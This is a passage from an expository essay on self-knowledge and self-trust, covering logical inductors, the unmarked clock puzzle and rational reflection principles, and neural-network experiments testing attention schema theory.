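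A reasoner can be uncertain about matters that calculation could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price *P*ₙ(*φ*) between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence *φ*, and one share in *φ* is worth a dollar if *φ* is true and nothing otherwise. In the background, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time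 (roughly, no reasonably efficient trader) can exploit it.

A logical inductor's prices can also cover sentences about those same prices. The theorem on introspection, for which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give a compact statement, concerns sequences of sentences *φ*₁, *φ*₂, … and of bounds *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ that a program can generate efficiently. For any such sequence of positive margins *δ*ₙ that shrinks to zero, there are errors *ε*ₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

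- if *a*ₙ + *δ*ₙ < *P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) < *b*ₙ − *δ*ₙ, then *P*ₙ("*a*ₙ < *P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) < *b*ₙ") > 1 − *ε*ₙ;
- if *P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) is below *a*ₙ − *δ*ₙ or above *b*ₙ + *δ*ₙ, then *P*ₙ("*a*ₙ < *P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) < *b*ₙ") < *ε*ₙ.

If a credence is clearly inside or clearly outside an interval, the reasoner comes to believe correctly which it is. The theorem does not cover credences within *δ*ₙ of either bound. Near a bound, a logical inductor is therefore in much the same position as the woman who could not tell exactly when she stopped feeling cold.

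Traders enforce the market's self-knowledge. Suppose the price of some sentence were well inside a given interval day after day, while shares in the statement that it was inside stayed cheap. A trader who sees both prices could buy the cheap shares and collect a dollar for each once the theorem prover had worked out what the price had been. To avoid endless losses of this kind, the market has to make its prices for statements about itself follow its actual prices.

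The paradoxical sentence also has a daily version, *χ*ₙ, which is equivalent to "the price of *χ*ₙ on day *n* is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of *χ*ₙ approaches 0.8 as *n* grows. They compare this to a person whose friend has a brain scanner and asks her how likely she thinks the claim "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. If she becomes confident that the claim is true, her confidence makes it false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, it becomes true. By ten, her credence is so close to 80% that she cannot tell which side it is on, and she thinks the scanner is about 80% likely to find the claim true.

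This works only because the rules limit the traders too. The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying a full share to selling one when the price reaches 0.8. Without this limit, a trader could buy a share of *χ*ₙ whenever its price was below 0.8, because the share would then be sure to pay a dollar, and sell one otherwise, because it would then be sure to be worthless. The trader would make more than 20 cents on each share it bought and at least 80 cents on each share it sold. No choice of prices could prevent these profits, so no logical inductor could exist.

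### Trusting a later self

Let *m* be some day after *n*. A logical inductor does not expect its credence in a sentence to go up or down on average:

*P*ₙ(*φ*ₙ) ≈ *E*ₙ(*P*ₘ(*φ*ₙ)),

where *E*ₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day *n*, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This is a reflection principle across time, related to one that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for people. It is too weak to count as self-trust. Suppose the reasoner gives *φ* a credence of 1/2 and expects to react perversely when it learns the answer, becoming certain that *φ* is false if it is true and certain that it is true if it is false. The expected later credence is still 1/2, but this reasoner obviously should not rely on its later self.

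Self-trust would seem to require that, if the reasoner learned that its later credence in *φ* would be above *p*, its present credence would rise to at least about *p*:

*P*(*φ* | later credence in *φ* > *p*) ≳ *p*.

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". The formula containing it replaces the principle that made the proof-based reasoner fail, "if I prove it, it is true", with one about high confidence, but the new principle is still too strong. Let *χ* be equivalent to "my later credence in *χ* will be below 0.8". If the reasoner learns that its later credence in *χ* will be above 0.8, it can conclude that *χ* is false, so its present credence in *χ* should fall to about 0. Even if the later self reasons well, the earlier self can do better because it has an exact reading of a number that the later self knows only approximately.

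Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the reading. They replace the sharp condition "later credence above *p*" with a weight, Ind(later credence > *p*), which is 0 up to *p*, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at *p* + *δ*. With *p* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.01, for example, a later credence of 0.805 has a weight of one half. The self-trust theorem is

*E*ₙ[1(*φ*ₙ) · Ind(*P*ₘ(*φ*ₙ) > *p*)] ≳ *p* · *E*ₙ[Ind(*P*ₘ(*φ*ₙ) > *p*)],

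where 1(*φ*ₙ) is 1 if *φ*ₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing both sides by the expected weight on the right would give the conditional form again, with the blurred condition in place of the sharp one. The theorem avoids this division in case the expected weight is zero.

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 20% chance that its later credence in *χ* will be above 0.8. The left side is 0, because *χ* is false whenever the weight is positive. With a sharp threshold, the right side would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the inequality would fail. With the blurred threshold, the weight depends on how far the later credence rises above 0.8, and a logical inductor's credence in such a sentence ends up extremely close to 0.8. If it never goes above 0.8001, the weight is at most 0.01, and the right side is at most 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0016. As the later credence gets closer to 0.8, the right side approaches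 zero and the conflict disappears.

This imprecision rarely matters in practice, because few decisions depend on whether a credence is 0.8 or 0.8001. Accepting it lets the reasoner have accurate beliefs about its own credences and learn from its future ones. Gödel's theorem still applies, so the reasoner's axioms do not prove their own consistency, and its credence in that consistency never approaches 1. But if the axioms are consistent, the reasoner learns to expect that the theorem prover will find no contradiction within any computable number of steps, even an enormous one. That covers any deadline an agent would actually face, though not every future proof.

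### Limits of the guarantees

All these theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without bound, so they guarantee little about any particular day. A market that set absurd prices for its first million days and then followed a logical inductor would itself be a logical inductor. The theorems also apply to sequences of sentences, so the reasoner may be badly wrong about any one sentence on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only poor bounds on how quickly the prices improve, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". No one could run it as an introspective component of a working system, but it might serve as a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

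A logical inductor is also not a method for making decisions. An agent that chooses between two actions has to estimate what would happen if it took each one, including the one it rejects. Garrabrant and colleagues do not know whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about such cases. The difficulty is that traders in the market correct a price by betting against it, and a bet on the results of an action that never happens doesn't pay out.

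The self-trust theorem also concerns later prices in the same market. If an agent rewrites its own program or builds a successor with a different design, the theorem doesn't cover the new reasoner's judgements, so it doesn't solve Weaver's harder problem, in which one machine has to approve everything another will do.

### Estimates from incomplete arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a method closer to how mathematicians make informed guesses. Their heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments *π* and returns a best guess *E*(*X*, *π*). If nothing in the arguments connects two events, it would treat them as independent. They want its guesses to behave like expected values, so that the estimate of *X* − *Y* equals the estimate of *X* minus the estimate of *Y*, and the estimate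 of a known number is the number itself.

These two conditions already give a modest kind of self-trust. Let *c* be the number that the estimator returns for *X*. Then

*E*(*X* − *c*, *π*) = *E*(*X*, *π*) − *c* = 0,

so the estimator does not expect its guess to be too high or too low. This treats *c* as a number already written down. If the question instead contains the instruction "run this estimator on *X* and *π*", the estimator needs a further argument, a record of that run, to know what *c* is. For most quantities the record is irrelevant to *X*, and the expected error remains zero. But suppose *X* is 1 if the estimator's guess for *X* is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The record then settles *X*, and an estimator that respects proofs has to change its guess. As with the logical inductor, exact access to its own output would show it an error that it could not have predicted before.

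Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that meets all their conditions. They also do not expect even a good estimator's guesses to improve with every valid argument it sees, because one valid argument can make a guess worse until another corrects it.

Christiano and colleagues use neighbouring primes to show how wrong an estimate can be. A whole number near *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*. An estimator that treats the primality of *x* and *x* + 1 as independent would estimate that there are about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of neighbouring primes up to *N*, and would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection the estimator has missed.

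## An unmarked clock, and doubt about one's own judgement

A logical inductor is unsure of its exact credences because some sentences refer to them. People can be unsure what they ought to believe simply because they don't see very well. Timothy Williamson imagined someone looking at a clock with no marks on its face. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, and Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, turned the case into a puzzle about rational self-doubt.

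The clock has only a minute hand, which jumps from one exact minute to the next. A viewer glances at it from a few feet away when the hand is at 20. She can see roughly where it points, but she can't tell 20 from 19 or 21. In a simplified version, the glance supports a credence of 1/3 in each of these three positions and none in any other. If the hand were at 21, the glance would support 1/3 each for 20, 21 and 22, and so on around the dial. The viewer knows all this about her eyesight, but since she doesn't know exactly where the hand is, she doesn't know which credences her glance supports.

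Her self-model here is her view of what her visual experience supports, and it is lossy because she can't tell neighbouring experiences apart. She may know exactly what her credences are, but she can't rule out that she has mistaken the experience produced by a hand at 19 or 21 for the one produced by a hand at 20. So even if she has responded perfectly, she gives only a 1/3 probability to having done so.

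### Two reflection principles

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future credences as a guide. If *C* is a person's credence function now and *C*₁ is her credence function tomorrow, his reflection principle is

*C*(*A* | *C*₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

If someone knows that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of a wet weekend, she should be 70% confident of it now. This makes sense if she will have learned more by then and will still be thinking clearly. But someone who expects to be drunk by midnight should not now be as confident in her driving as she will be then.

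Rational reflection replaces the future credence with the credence that the person's evidence supports today. Write *R*(*A*) for this "right" credence, whatever it is:

*C*(*A* | *R*(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

Her credence in *A* must therefore be an average of the values she thinks *R*(*A*) might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

Christensen motivates the principle with two people who are both 70% confident that a Democrat will be the next US president. Ava suspects that she has weighed her evidence imperfectly but has no idea in which direction she erred, so she can reasonably stay at 70%. Brayden, a Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chances of outcomes he dislikes, so he should become less confident. In another case, a pilot works out that he has enough fuel to reach a distant airstrip, then notices that his altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height,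 a lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning while they feel well. The altimeter reading has no bearing on the fuel, but he should still trust his calculation less, even if the altimeter is faulty and his reasoning was fine.

The clock viewer violates the principle. She has a credence of 1/3 that the hand is at 19. That is the right credence if the hand is at 19 or 20, but the right credence is 0 if the hand is at 21. The average of the credences she thinks might be right is therefore 2/9. She thinks her 1/3 may be too high but cannot be too low, which seems to put her in Brayden's position. Christensen's own version, in which the viewer's credences form a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the true position, has the same problem.

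As Elga states it, rational reflection requires a person to adopt a whole set of credences on the supposition that it is the right one. Suppose the right credences are 1/3 each for the hand being at 19, 20 and 21. Under the principle, the viewer should then be 1/3 confident that the hand is at 20. But those credences are right only if the hand is at 20, so on that supposition she should be certain that it is.

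The same conflict arises without clocks. Let *P* be any set of credences that might be the right one. If a person supposes that *P* is right, then under that supposition she should be certain that *P* is right. Rational reflection requires her to adopt *P* under that supposition, so *P* must already include certainty that *P* is right. Anyone who follows the principle must therefore be certain that rationality requires certainty about what is rational.

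Christensen rejects the idea that the viewer ought to be certain of the hand's position, because she has no grounds for being certain that she hasn't confused two very similar experiences. He does see some attraction in the idea, since each position gives her a slightly different experience, whereas a doctor who is 80% confident of hepatitis may have exactly the same evidence about patients with and without the disease. As a fallback, he is prepared to accept that she violates some rational ideal whatever she believes.

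McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, argues that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, so the criticisms of rational reflection fail. Even if this answers the clock example, Elga's general proof does not depend on errors of either kind, because it assumes only that a rational person can be unsure what is rational.

### Elga's revised principle

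Elga compares the sets of credences that might be right to a panel of advisers, only one of whom is the true expert. Suppose someone tells you that the expert is Sherlock. You shouldn't simply copy Sherlock's opinions, because Sherlock may be unsure who the expert is and you now know. You should adopt the opinions Sherlock would have if he knew it too. The revised principle is

*C*(*A* | *P* is right) = *P*(*A* | *P* is right).

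The clock viewer satisfies it. If she learns that the right credences are 1/3 each for 19, 20 and 21, she becomes certain of 20, and so would anyone who started with those credences and learned that they were right.

Elga also explains why the viewer's doubts differ from an ordinary admission of overconfidence. In the simplified case, she is certain that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 21, but thinks there is a 2/3 chance that her credence in this should be only 2/3. That credence is right only if the hand is at 19 or 21, and in both cases her belief is true, so learning that her evidence supports less confidence would confirm that belief. By contrast, if an optimist about peace talks learns that his evidence supports only 66% credence in success, what he learns doesn't make success more likely, and his confidence should fall to about 66%.

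The objection to the revised principle is that it is too weak. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with two possibilities, *a* and *b*. If *a* is true, the expert is 80% confident of *b*, and if *b* is true, the expert is 80% confident of *a*. A person undecided between *a* and *b* satisfies Elga's principle with respect to this expert, because once she learns the expert's opinions, she can work out the truth. Yet she would be foolish to let the expert place a bet for her. The principle governs only how she treats the expert's opinions after correcting them for the new information, so the uncorrected opinions can be systematically misleading. Dorst and colleagues accept the principle as necessary for deference but not sufficient.

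### Odd or even

The simplified clock produces misleading evidence of this kind. Suppose the viewer has to say whether the hand is at an odd or an even minute. When it is at 20, two of the three positions she considers, 19 and 21, are odd, so her glance supports a credence of 2/3 in "odd". When it is at 21, two of the three are even, so it supports a credence of only 1/3. Her evidence therefore favours "odd" exactly when the hand is at an even minute. If she bets at even odds on the answer her evidence favours, she always loses, whereas without looking she would win half the time.

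If her eyesight is a little better, the glance might support 0.6 for the true position and 0.2 for each neighbour. Her credence in "odd" is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 with the hand at 20, and 0.6 with the hand at 21. The evidence now favours "odd" exactly when "odd" is true, so the same bets always win. She still doubts that her credences are the right ones, since she gives that a probability of only 0.6, but she does well to follow them on this question. With three possible positions, the evidence starts to favour the correct answer once the true position gets more than half of the credence.

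She satisfies Elga's principle with either kind of eyesight, so the principle can't tell her which glance to rely on.

### Total Trust

A better test asks what happens when a person learns that the right credence is at least some value, instead of learning it exactly. Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that if the right credence tends to be higher when a claim is true, such news can never count against the claim. This suggests the condition

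*C*(*A* | *R*(*A*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Supposing that the evidence makes *A* at least 70% likely, one should be at least 70% confident of *A*. A logical inductor's self-trust has the same form, but with its own later credence in place of the credence the evidence supports. The first clock fails this test because the evidence supports a credence of at least 2/3 in "odd" only when the hand is at an even minute. The second clock passes the test on that question.

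Dorst had conjectured that a version of this condition, extended to conditional credences, was enough to make an expert's credences safe to use in any decision. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three possibilities and a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13. The expert expects the bet to make money whichever possibility is true. The person deferring to the expert satisfies Dorst's condition but expects the bet to lose 0.26 on average, so she would be better off deciding for herself.

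Their replacement, Total Trust, applies to estimates of any quantity *X*, such as the payoff of a bet, and not only to credences in single claims:

*E*(*X* | *E*ᴿ(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Here *E* is the person's own estimate and *E*ᴿ is the expert's, or in the present case the estimate her evidence supports. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to two other conditions:

- In every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences choose as by choosing herself.
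- She expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own, on every measure of accuracy by which people expect their own estimates to score better than any fixed alternative.

The range of accuracy measures matters, because expecting the expert's credences to have a smaller squared error does not guarantee even the simpler condition.

The second clock is reliable about odd and even, but it fails Total Trust. Suppose someone has not looked yet and thinks all sixty positions are equally likely. She can take a bet that gains 1 point if the hand is at 19 or 21, loses 0.1 if it is at 20, and loses 10 if it is anywhere else. If the hand is at 20, the glance supports taking the bet, with an expected gain of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If it is at 19, the glance leaves a 0.2 chance of 18, so the expected result is 0.6 − 0.02 − 2 = −1.42, and she should refuse. The same is true at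 21, and the bet looks even worse at every other position. If she follows her evidence, she takes the bet only when the hand is at 20, and so loses 0.1. She would do better to decide before looking to refuse the bet.

Her certainty conflicts with Total Trust. When the hand is at 20, the glance makes her certain that it is somewhere from 19 to 21, but not certain that she ought to be certain of this. Total Trust requires what Dorst and colleagues call positive access: anyone who ought to be certain of something ought to be certain that she ought to be.

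They also prove exactly which patterns of doubt are compatible with Total Trust. Each set of credences that might be right must be an average of the other sets its owner thinks might be right and the set it would become if its owner learned that it was right. The person deferring must also have credences that are an average of the sets that might be right. On the second clock, a viewer at 20 who learned that her credences were right would be certain of 20. The other sets she considers possible, those for 19 and 21, give some credence to 18 and 22, so any average that includes them must too. Her own credences give those positions none, so they are not such an average.

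A third clock passes. A glance at it supports a credence of 1/3 in the true position and half as much for each further minute in either direction, so 1/6 for each neighbour, 1/12 for the next position on each side, and so on. (The exact figures differ very slightly because the dial is a circle.) The credences for a hand at 20 are then 0.2 times certainty of 20, plus 0.4 times the credences for a hand at 19, plus 0.4 times the credences for a hand at 21. For instance, the chance of 21 is 0.4 × 1/12 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/6, which matches the figure for a neighbour given above. The table below compares the three clocks for someone who thinks all positions equally likely before she looks. Without looking, her squared error on "odd or even" would be 0.25.

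| Credences the glance supports | Credence in the right answer to "odd or even?" | Squared error | Trustworthy on "odd or even?" | Trustworthy on every question about the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 on the true position, 1/3 on each neighbour | 1/3 | 0.44 | No | No |
| 0.6 on the true position, 0.2 on each neighbour | 0.6 | 0.16 | Yes | No |
| 1/3 on the true position, halving with each minute | 5/9 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

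The third viewer is exactly as unsure as the first that her credences are right, and much less sure than the second. Her advantage is that she never rules a position out altogether. That may also describe a glance more realistically. If so, the clock is not a counterexample to the idea that evidence is always worth trusting. But if a glance can rule out 22 when the hand is at 20, and people can't always tell when it has, as Williamson's argument against luminosity suggests, then some bets on one's own evidence are bad.

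Few people need to trust an adviser on every question, and trusting her on one question doesn't require her to be calibrated. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a weather forecaster faces four equally common kinds of day. She is certain of rain on one and of dry weather on another, and she is right both times. On the other two she gives rain a 60% chance, but it rains on only one of them, so her 60% is too high. A client can buy a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. He thinks rain is 50% likely, so on his own he would decline and gain nothing. If he lets the forecaster decide, she buys the ticket on three of the four kinds of day, with results of +45, +45 and −55 cents, so he gains an average of almost 9 cents a day across all four. But he has to hand over the decision before he hears her forecast, because once he hears "60%" he does better to decline.

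### The case for certainty

Some philosophers deny that a rational person can be in the viewer's position. Dorst names Michael Titelbaum, Declan Smithies and Bernhard Salow among those who hold that rational people are always certain what their evidence supports, though Salow later helped to develop Total Trust, which allows them to be unsure. Titelbaum starts from the premise that it is never rational to hold a belief while also believing that one's situation forbids it. Suppose a person's evidence requires her to believe *A* but also makes it rational for her to think that believing *A* is forbidden. If she believes *A*, she holds the irrational combination. If she doesn't, she fails to believe what her evidence requires. Titelbaum concludes that evidence can never make it rational to be mistaken in this way about what rationality requires.

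At the other extreme, Williamson used his example of the unmarked clock to argue that a person can know something even though it is very improbable, on her own evidence, that she knows it.

Dorst defends a position in between with an argument from disagreement. You and a colleague look at two spoons of nearly equal length, and you are 70% confident that the top one is longer, which is in fact what the evidence supports. Then you discover that your colleague, who has the same evidence, is less confident. If you were certain that the evidence supported 70%, you could conclude that she had misjudged it and ignore her opinion, since she has no other information about the spoons. But surely you should become less confident that the top spoon is longer, so you should not have been certain what the evidence supported.

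The argument is unlikely to persuade Titelbaum, who would reject the premise that you should lose confidence. He thinks anyone who has judged the evidence correctly may stand by that judgement. The pilot seems to me a harder case for his side. If the pilot's altimeter is faulty and he has reasoned perfectly, the certainty view implies that he should be sure his reasoning is sound, despite a reading that would worry any competent pilot. Elga, who uses a similar case, calls this kind of answer desperate.

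Titelbaum's premise also doesn't require certainty. On the first clock, a viewer at 20 is 2/3 confident that "the hand is at an odd minute, and my evidence doesn't support being 2/3 confident of that." This is close to the irrational combination Titelbaum objects to. Dorst proves that his trust condition rules out all cases of this form, while still letting people doubt that their credences are right.

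It also limits how large the doubts can be. Someone who ought to be at least 90% confident that she ought to be at least 90% confident of *A* must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident of *A*. If her credence in *A* should be 0.1, she can give a probability of at most 1/9 to the claim that it should be 0.9 or more. If her credence should be 0.5, the limit is 5/9.

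## A network that keeps a rough model of its own attention

Researchers can test how an artificial neural network manages without its self-model, whereas nobody can take away the clock viewer's sense of how well she sees. Several groups have built networks that steer a small window of clear vision, given them a record of where the window is, and then removed or scrambled the record. They were testing the attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed since 2011.

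### The theory

Attention lets a brain process a few things thoroughly instead of everything superficially. A sudden flash attracts attention automatically, but people can also direct it deliberately, as when searching a crowd for a friend. According to attention schema theory, the brain controls deliberate attention with a simplified model of attention, the attention schema, much as it controls the arm with the body schema. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, describe a model with two parts. The descriptive part represents the current state of attention, and the predictive part represents how attention is likely to move and what it will affect. They also cite experiments in which a stimulus attracts people's attention without their being aware of the stimulus. These people cannot deliberately keep their attention on it, or suppress it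 when it is a distraction. According to the theory, they lose this control because their attention schema does not represent what they are attending to.

The theory also makes a claim about consciousness. The body schema is a simplified model of the body, and after an amputation it can go on representing the missing arm, which the person then feels as a phantom limb. The attention schema is also simplified and leaves out neurons and synapses. Wilterson and Graziano argue that people who rely on it come to believe in something non-physical inside them that moves around and takes hold of things, which they call subjective awareness. An AI system with a suitable model of its own attention might report something similar, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that on this theory it would not be lying. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) raises the main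 objection, that a model of attention could help with control without its contents explaining everything people believe and report about experience. The network experiments test only whether the model helps with control.

### A spotlight and a map of the spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano trained a network to play a simple game of catch. A ball, one black pixel, appears in the top row of a 10 × 10 field and falls one row at a time. It moves diagonally until it is above a randomly chosen end point, then drops straight down. At each step, the other pixels turn black or grey at random, so the ball is almost invisible. This noise covers the whole field except the bottom row, where the network moves a paddle three pixels wide, and a 3 × 3 spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, and after that the network has to move it, one pixel at a time in any direction. At each of the ten steps, the network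 gains half a point if the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point if it isn't. It also gains two points for catching the ball or loses two for missing it.

The network receives a second 10 × 10 array, the attention schema, which is grey except for a 3 × 3 black square at the spotlight's current position. The network starts with random connections, so it has to learn what both arrays mean. It can also use a record of the earlier steps in the same game.

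After 150,000 training games, the network scored about 3.5 of 5 points for tracking by keeping the ball in the spotlight on about 8.5 of the ten steps. It caught about 70% of the balls. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the second array in the trained network, its performance fell sharply. The network may only have learned to depend on the array, so they also trained networks that never had it. Those networks scored only about 0.4 points for tracking, or about 5.4 of the ten steps. The results varied little across five runs with different random starting connections.

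The array gives the spotlight's exact position but omits almost everything else about attention. It doesn't include the ball or indicate that vision is clearer inside the spotlight, which is the reason for moving the spotlight. When Wilterson and Graziano filled the spotlight with noise in one test, the array was the same as with a working spotlight, so it is lossy in the strict sense. The network had to learn from rewards what the spotlight was good for, and it stored this in its connections. Wilterson and Graziano regard this knowledge as the predictive part of the schema, which the network could not learn effectively without the descriptive part.

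Wilterson and Graziano argue that a network without the array still has the information it needs, because the spotlight appears in the visual field as a clear patch in the noise. But the patch is hard to find. When half the pixels are black, any 3 × 3 patch of noise has about a 2% chance of looking as clear as the spotlight, with at most one black pixel, and the spotlight could be in any of 64 places, so a single frame can easily contain a false spotlight. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might manage without the array. Their result shows that an explicit record made learning much easier for this network, but it doesn't settle whether every controller of attention needs one.

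### A schema that the network makes for itself

In that experiment the researchers supplied the schema, and its record of position was perfect. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, let the network determine how to use the second array. The black square started at the spotlight's position. At each step the network moved the spotlight and the square separately, each either straight down, down and left, or down and right, and it got no reward for keeping them together. Unlike the earlier network, this network had no record of previous steps.

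Piefke and colleagues measured how much the square revealed about the spotlight by training a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess among 64 positions. But much of that accuracy came from the square and the spotlight starting together and always moving down together, so that even a square that moved left and right at random revealed the position 40% of the time. The other 21 percentage points came from how the original network had learned to move the square.

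Even so, the network did as well as one with an exact, hard-wired copy of the spotlight's position. The table gives the average scores for both networks and for three versions without a useful square, along with percentages calculated from those scores.

| Second array | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Steps with the ball in the spotlight | Catching score (maximum 2) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
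| Square that the network moves as it likes | 3.74 | 97% | 1.73 | 93% |
| Exact copy of the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 97% | 1.77 | 94% |
| Square moves at random after training | 0.93 | 62% | −0.03 | 49% |
| Array removed after training | −0.82 | 40% | −0.89 | 28% |
| No array during training | −0.39 | 45% | −0.84 | 29% |

The third row is the best evidence that the network used the square. Removing the array altogether gives the network an input unlike any in its training, which could disrupt it for other reasons. A randomly moving square still looks normal but is no longer connected to the rest of the game.

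An imprecise square was enough because the network could combine it with the visual field. A separate network located the spotlight 60% of the time from the visual field alone, and 81% of the time when it also had the square. The playing network also did not need the exact position, since a spotlight three pixels wide can be a pixel off and still contain the ball. As with the agent that had to decide whether to answer or abstain, the lost information did no harm because the task did not require it.

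Piefke and colleagues count any array that carries information about the state of attention as an attention schema. This definition is broad, because the spotlight nearly always contained the ball. A square that followed the ball would therefore also show roughly where the spotlight was, and would help to find it in the noise. An experimenter could move the spotlight off the ball and check which one the square followed.

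### When the schema is worth having

Piefke and colleagues also trained one network at each of five noise levels: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% black pixels. They measured how useful the square was by how much worse the network performed when the square moved at random. The square was most useful at 50% and much less useful at either extreme. At 100%, the spotlight is obvious because every pixel outside it is black, and at 0%, the ball is visible wherever it is, so the network hardly needs the spotlight.

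Without the square, the spotlight was hardest to locate at 25% noise, partly because a patch of noise looks as clear as the real spotlight about 30% of the time at that level, compared with 2% at 50% noise and about 0.01% at 75%. Training also took longest at 25%, with 11,486 rounds, compared with 5,797 at 50% and 222 at 100%. Piefke and colleagues conclude that the schema helps most when the network cannot easily infer the state of its attention from its input. The results fit this conclusion only approximately, since the square was most useful at 50% noise and the spotlight was hardest to find at 25%. They also come from a single network at each noise level, which is not much evidence.

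At 100% noise, the square still carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving square would have, but the network performed almost as well when the square did move at random. So a system can contain information about its own state and make little use of it. Someone who can read a self-model from a network still has to disturb that self-model to find out whether the network relies on it.

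Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the network a lot of help. It could only move a ready-made square of the right size, and they do not know whether a schema would develop in a part of the network without such structure. Giving the network a memory or making it larger might also make the schema less useful.

### Attention that others can read

Graziano and his colleagues think that a model of one's own attention also helps in understanding other people's attention. Researchers have tested this idea with transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots. In a transformer, attention consists of numerical scores that determine how much each part of the input affects the next stage of processing. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a control module, using games in which several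 agents had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. The arrangement closest to the theory, in which the module predicted the result of attention and could switch individual scores off, did best. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) used a similar design in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. One network, the sender, sorted photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The researchers saved its attention scores and trained a second network, the receiver, to distinguish real sets of scores from shuffled ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Receivers were right 80.9% of the time when both networks had attention schemas, 70.6% when only the sender had one, 54.6% when only the receiver had one, and 52.8% when neither did. The schemas made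 no significant difference to how well the networks sorted photographs.

A schema mattered much more in the sender than in the receiver, so its main effect was to make a network easier for another network to interpret. Schemas seem to have had the same effect when pairs of networks coloured in a picture together and lost points for choosing the same pixels. Rewards averaged 2.04 for two networks with schemas, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for two without. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more pixels as training went on, which suggests that it had learned to predict its partner.

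It is less clear that self-modelling caused the effect. As in Liu and colleagues' design, the networks with schemas could switch off some of their attention scores, and the receivers judged the scores that remained. Senders without schemas could not do this. Switching scores off may by itself make the rest easier to tell from shuffled ones, and Farrell and colleagues did not test a network that could switch scores off without predicting them. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) also builds an attention schema into transformers, and aims to manage attention better within a single network.

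### Networks that become simpler by predicting themselves

A self-model may be easier to build if the system itself changes to suit it. In Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, networks learned to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own internal activations. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

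total error = *w*₁ · (classification error) + *w*₂ · (average squared difference between *â* and *a*),

where *a* stands for the actual activations and *â* for the network's predictions of them. Because *a* also depends on the network's connections, training can reduce the second error by improving the predictions or by making the activations more predictable.

Premakumar and colleagues found that self-prediction made networks simpler on two measures. The connection weights in the final layer clustered more closely, and an estimate of the network's effective number of dimensions fell, generally by more when self-prediction counted for more in training. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on film reviews. When self-prediction counted for too much, at the two highest settings, the two smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task. That fits the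 formula, since activations that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless for recognising digits.

This may help explain why Farrell and colleagues' networks with schemas were easier to read. But Premakumar and colleagues compared self-predicting networks only with networks that had no second task, so some other second task might simplify a network just as much. Self-prediction was also less demanding than it sounds, because the final layer of the digit networks received the activations it had to predict and could in principle have copied them. The experiments show how training for self-prediction changes a network, but they don't show that the network ever used its predictions.

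### The good regulator theorem

Wilterson and Graziano support their theory with what they call a general principle of engineering, that any good controller needs a model of what it controls. The usual source for this principle is a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. If the theorem proved what its title claims, researchers would have little need to test whether an attention controller benefits from a schema.

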